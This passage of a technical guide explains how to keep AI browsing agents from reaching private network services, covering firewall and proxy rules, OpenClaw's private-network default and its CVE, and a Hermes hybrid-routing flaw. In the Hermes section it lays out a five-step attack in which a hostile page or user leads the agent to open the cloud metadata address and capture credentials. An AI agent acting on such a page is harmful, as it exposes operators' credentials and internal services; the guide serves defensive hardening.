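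If the proxy runs on another machine, say 10.0.0.6, the operator can use firewall rules on the server instead. Linux tests each packet against a list of rules in order, until one of them accepts or drops it. The browser needs three:

1. Accept packets that belong to a connection the firewall has already allowed.
2. Accept new connections from the browser's network to 10.0.0.6 on the proxy's port.
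3. Drop everything else from the browser's network.

A direct request to the status page doesn't match either of the first two rules, so the third drops it. The same happens if the request comes from a redirect, a background script or DNS rebinding, because the rules match on the packet's destination address, regardless of the URL that led to it. They also drop any WebRTC packets that don't go through the proxy.

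The operator has to put these rules in Docker's `DOCKER-USER` list, which Linux processes before Docker's own firewall rules. Once Docker's rules have accepted a packet, rules further down never apply to it. `DOCKER-USER` covers only packets that the server forwards, so the operator needs another rule for packets addressed to the server to protect services running there. If the container has an IPv6 address, IPv6 needs matching rules too. According to Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls*, Docker creates no rules for containers that use host networking.

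These rules belong on the host because a hostile page that took over the browser's container might be able to change rules inside it. To change the host's rules, the page would also have to break out of the container. Breaking out of a virtual machine is harder because it doesn't share the host's kernel. But a virtual machine needs the same network rules, because a browser inside it can also open the status page if it has an ordinary network connection.

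The proxy's settings also need checking. The proxy for Hermes Agent's command-line sandbox blocks loopback, private and link-local addresses if the operator leaves its deny list unset, but according to Nous Research, setting the list to an empty value turns this protection off.

### Browsers hosted elsewhere

A browser rented from a provider such as Browserbase can't open the company's status page at 10.0.0.20, because on the provider's network that address belongs to another machine or to none. The provider has to keep its customers' browsers away from its own services, and the operator has to trust the provider with the pages and logins the agent uses.

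Hosted systems can have their own metadata services. Trend Micro's *require mmdsv2 for agentcore runtime* explains how to check whether a runtime in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, requires version 2 of its metadata service. Trend Micro classes runtimes that don't as vulnerable to SSRF. An operator who rents only a browser usually can't check or change such settings.

Some companies want a hosted agent to use their private services, and cloud providers offer connections for this. Google Cloud's *multi agent private networking patterns* describes hosted agents that can reach databases with private addresses, internal load balancers and, through a VPN, networks outside Google's cloud. Routing determines which of these an agent can reach, and firewall policies determine which connections it may make. The description covers agents in general, but a browser running in such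 a network would have the same access. A company that connects a browser to let it read the internal wiki should allow only the wiki's address and port, or a requester may be able to open the status page as well.

### The dispute over the default

Many developers use a browsing agent mainly to test websites that run only on their own machines. For this reason, Tan's *url-validation.ts*, part of the gstack toolkit for coding agents, allows localhost and private addresses and blocks only cloud metadata services. Nous Research lists other legitimate uses of private addresses, including internal wikis and AI models that run on a home network.

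OpenClaw has tried both blocking and allowing private-network access by default. Its *fix(browser): unify SSRF guard path for navigation* blocked private and metadata destinations unless the operator chose otherwise. Despite its title, *fix(security): harden browser SSRF defaults and migrate legacy key* then allowed them unless the operator turned on a strict mode. OpenClaw called this the "trusted-operator model" and applied the same assumption to a web search tool that followed redirects to find each source's final address.

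The model suits someone who runs OpenClaw at home and is the only person giving it instructions. That person can already open the router's settings page and the unfinished website, so blocking the browser from them is mostly an inconvenience. If the agent also has a command line, as Hermes does, it can reach the same services without the browser.

But trusting the operator isn't enough if other people can influence the browser. The company trusts its staff, but not every visitor to its website or the author of every page those visitors submit. The comparison with a command line is also incomplete, because a command runs only if the model writes it, while a browser runs scripts from every page it opens, whether or not the model has been manipulated.

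The wrong default is also easier to notice if the software refuses private addresses, because a developer who needs one gets an error and can add an exception. If the software allows them, an operator who needed them blocked may not find out until someone has read a private page.

OpenClaw went back to refusing private-network access by default in version 2026.4.14, and the earlier open default was recorded as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-43527. GitLab's *CVE-2026-43527* (2026) classifies it as both an insecure default and SSRF. OSV dates the advisory to 17 April 2026 and lists two severity scores, 7.7 and 6.9, from different versions of the scoring system. OpenClaw had documented the open default, but the earlier code could still surprise an operator who listed a few allowed hostnames and left the main setting alone. This configuration allowed access to the whole private network, although the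 list might suggest that everything else was blocked.

Refusing private-network access is the better default for an agent that browses the open web, though allowing it is easier to defend in a tool that developers use only on their own sites. Long-time OpenClaw operators should check their saved settings, because the new default doesn't override an explicit choice. When OpenClaw renamed the setting, its migration tool also kept private access on if either the old or the new name was set to `true`.

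### The Hermes hybrid-routing flaw

Hermes Agent can use two browsers in one conversation. If the operator has chosen a cloud browser, Hermes opens public addresses there and starts a local Chromium for private ones. The agent can then read GitHub in the cloud browser and check a dashboard at `localhost:3000` without sending the private address to the cloud provider. Nous Research calls this hybrid routing, and it is on by default.

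In the original version, Hermes skipped its safety check whenever it chose the local browser. This was intentional for localhost, which the check would have refused. But Hermes also classified link-local addresses as private, including the metadata address, so an attack could have gone like this:

1. A hostile page or user persuades the agent to open the metadata address.
2. Hermes classifies the address as private and chooses the local browser.
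3. Because it has chosen the local browser, Hermes skips the safety check.
4. The local browser runs on Hermes's own machine, so it reaches that machine's metadata service.
5. The agent takes a snapshot of the page, which may contain the machine's cloud credentials.

Choosing a cloud browser had therefore removed a protection. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)* (2026) lists the fix, pull request 21228, among eight highest-priority security fixes. Since that release, on 7 May 2026, Hermes has refused metadata addresses in hybrid routing too. Running the full safety check on every address would have been simpler, but would have blocked localhost and made the feature useless.

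The fix left the rest of the private network open. Nous Research warns that when Hermes runs on a server, the agent can use the local browser to open that server's loopback services and other services on its network. This works even if `security.allow_private_urls` is off, because that setting doesn't control the local browser. If the company's summariser used Hermes in this way, a visitor could get the status page by asking for it. To prevent this, the operator has to set `browser.auto_local_for_private_urls` to false.

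Hybrid routing handles redirects well. Hermes chooses which browser to use based on the addresses in the model's code. So if a public page redirects to 10.0.0.20, the redirect stays in the cloud browser, which can't reach the company's network.

### Making an exception narrow

Turning on a general switch for private addresses is the easiest way to let an agent test a private website, but it allows far more than the test needs. In Hermes, `security.allow_private_urls` opens private addresses to the browser, the web tools, image fetching and downloads from messaging apps. Nous Research advises against turning it on for public-facing agents.

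Suppose one of the company's developers wants an agent to test an unfinished website at 10.0.0.40 on port 3000. The operator can allow this without giving the agent access to the status page:

1. Require the developer to log in, and accept instructions for this task only from that account.
2. Start a new browser with an empty profile in its own container. Leave the public summariser's browser as it is.
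3. Have the proxy allow this container to connect to 10.0.0.40 on port 3000, and refuse every other private address and port.
4. If the test doesn't need public websites, refuse those too. The agent then can't open a stranger's page or send what it reads to one.
5. Delete the container and the proxy rule when the test ends.

The port matters when allowing an exception because one machine often runs several services. OpenClaw makes exceptions by hostname, so allowing `localhost` for a website on port 3000 also allows every other port on that machine. One of these may be the browser's own debugging port, which is 18800 in an OpenClaw example configuration. A proxy or firewall rule can specify the port.

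An employee may be allowed to log in to the agent but not to read the payroll site, so the operator should grant each exception to named people, not to everyone who can log in. If the private service has its own login, the agent should use an account with only the permissions the task needs.

Sometimes the operator can avoid an exception by moving the website into a container on the same internal network as the browser's container. The browser can then open the website without any access to the company's network. Docker lets containers on a network created by the operator find each other by name, but it also opens all their ports to each other, so nothing else should share that network.

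Some websites work only at `localhost`. For these, Docker can attach the browser's container to the network namespace of the website's container. The browser can then open the website at an address such as `localhost:3000`, but it still can't reach services on the host's loopback. The browser also gets whatever outside access the website's container has, so the website's container needs the same restrictions as the browser.

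### A separate rule for the control endpoint

The control software also needs to connect to the browser, often at a private address such as 10.0.0.42 in OpenClaw's example. A rule that blocks every private address would prevent this connection. Allowing private access in general would fix it, but would also let the browser's pages open anything on the network. The control endpoint should have its own rule that lets the control software connect to one host and port without letting pages open that address.

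OpenClaw's strict mode covered control endpoints, but OpenClaw did not apply it when saving a new browser profile. GitLab's *GHSA-j4c5-89f5-f3pm* (2026) describes how someone could create a profile with a private or metadata address as its control endpoint, which OpenClaw's routine status checks could later contact. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw. The advisory lists the severity as low, while GitLab's score is 5.4 out of 10 (medium).

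A firewall around the browser's container would not have stopped those requests, because they came from OpenClaw itself, so OpenClaw's process also needs its own outbound rule. According to the advisory, OpenClaw allowed private control endpoints by default. The advisory appeared after the default for web pages had become strict, so an operator shouldn't assume the two defaults match.

Control software should check the endpoint each time it connects, because a saved hostname may resolve to a new address. The endpoint's first reply usually contains a WebSocket address for further commands, which the software should also check.

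The operator also has to prevent other machines from connecting to the endpoint. Docker publishes a container's port on all of the host's network interfaces by default, so publishing port 9222 this way could let anyone on the company's network control the browser. If the control software runs on the same host, the operator can publish the port on 127.0.0.1 only. If it runs elsewhere, a firewall rule should accept connections only from that machine.
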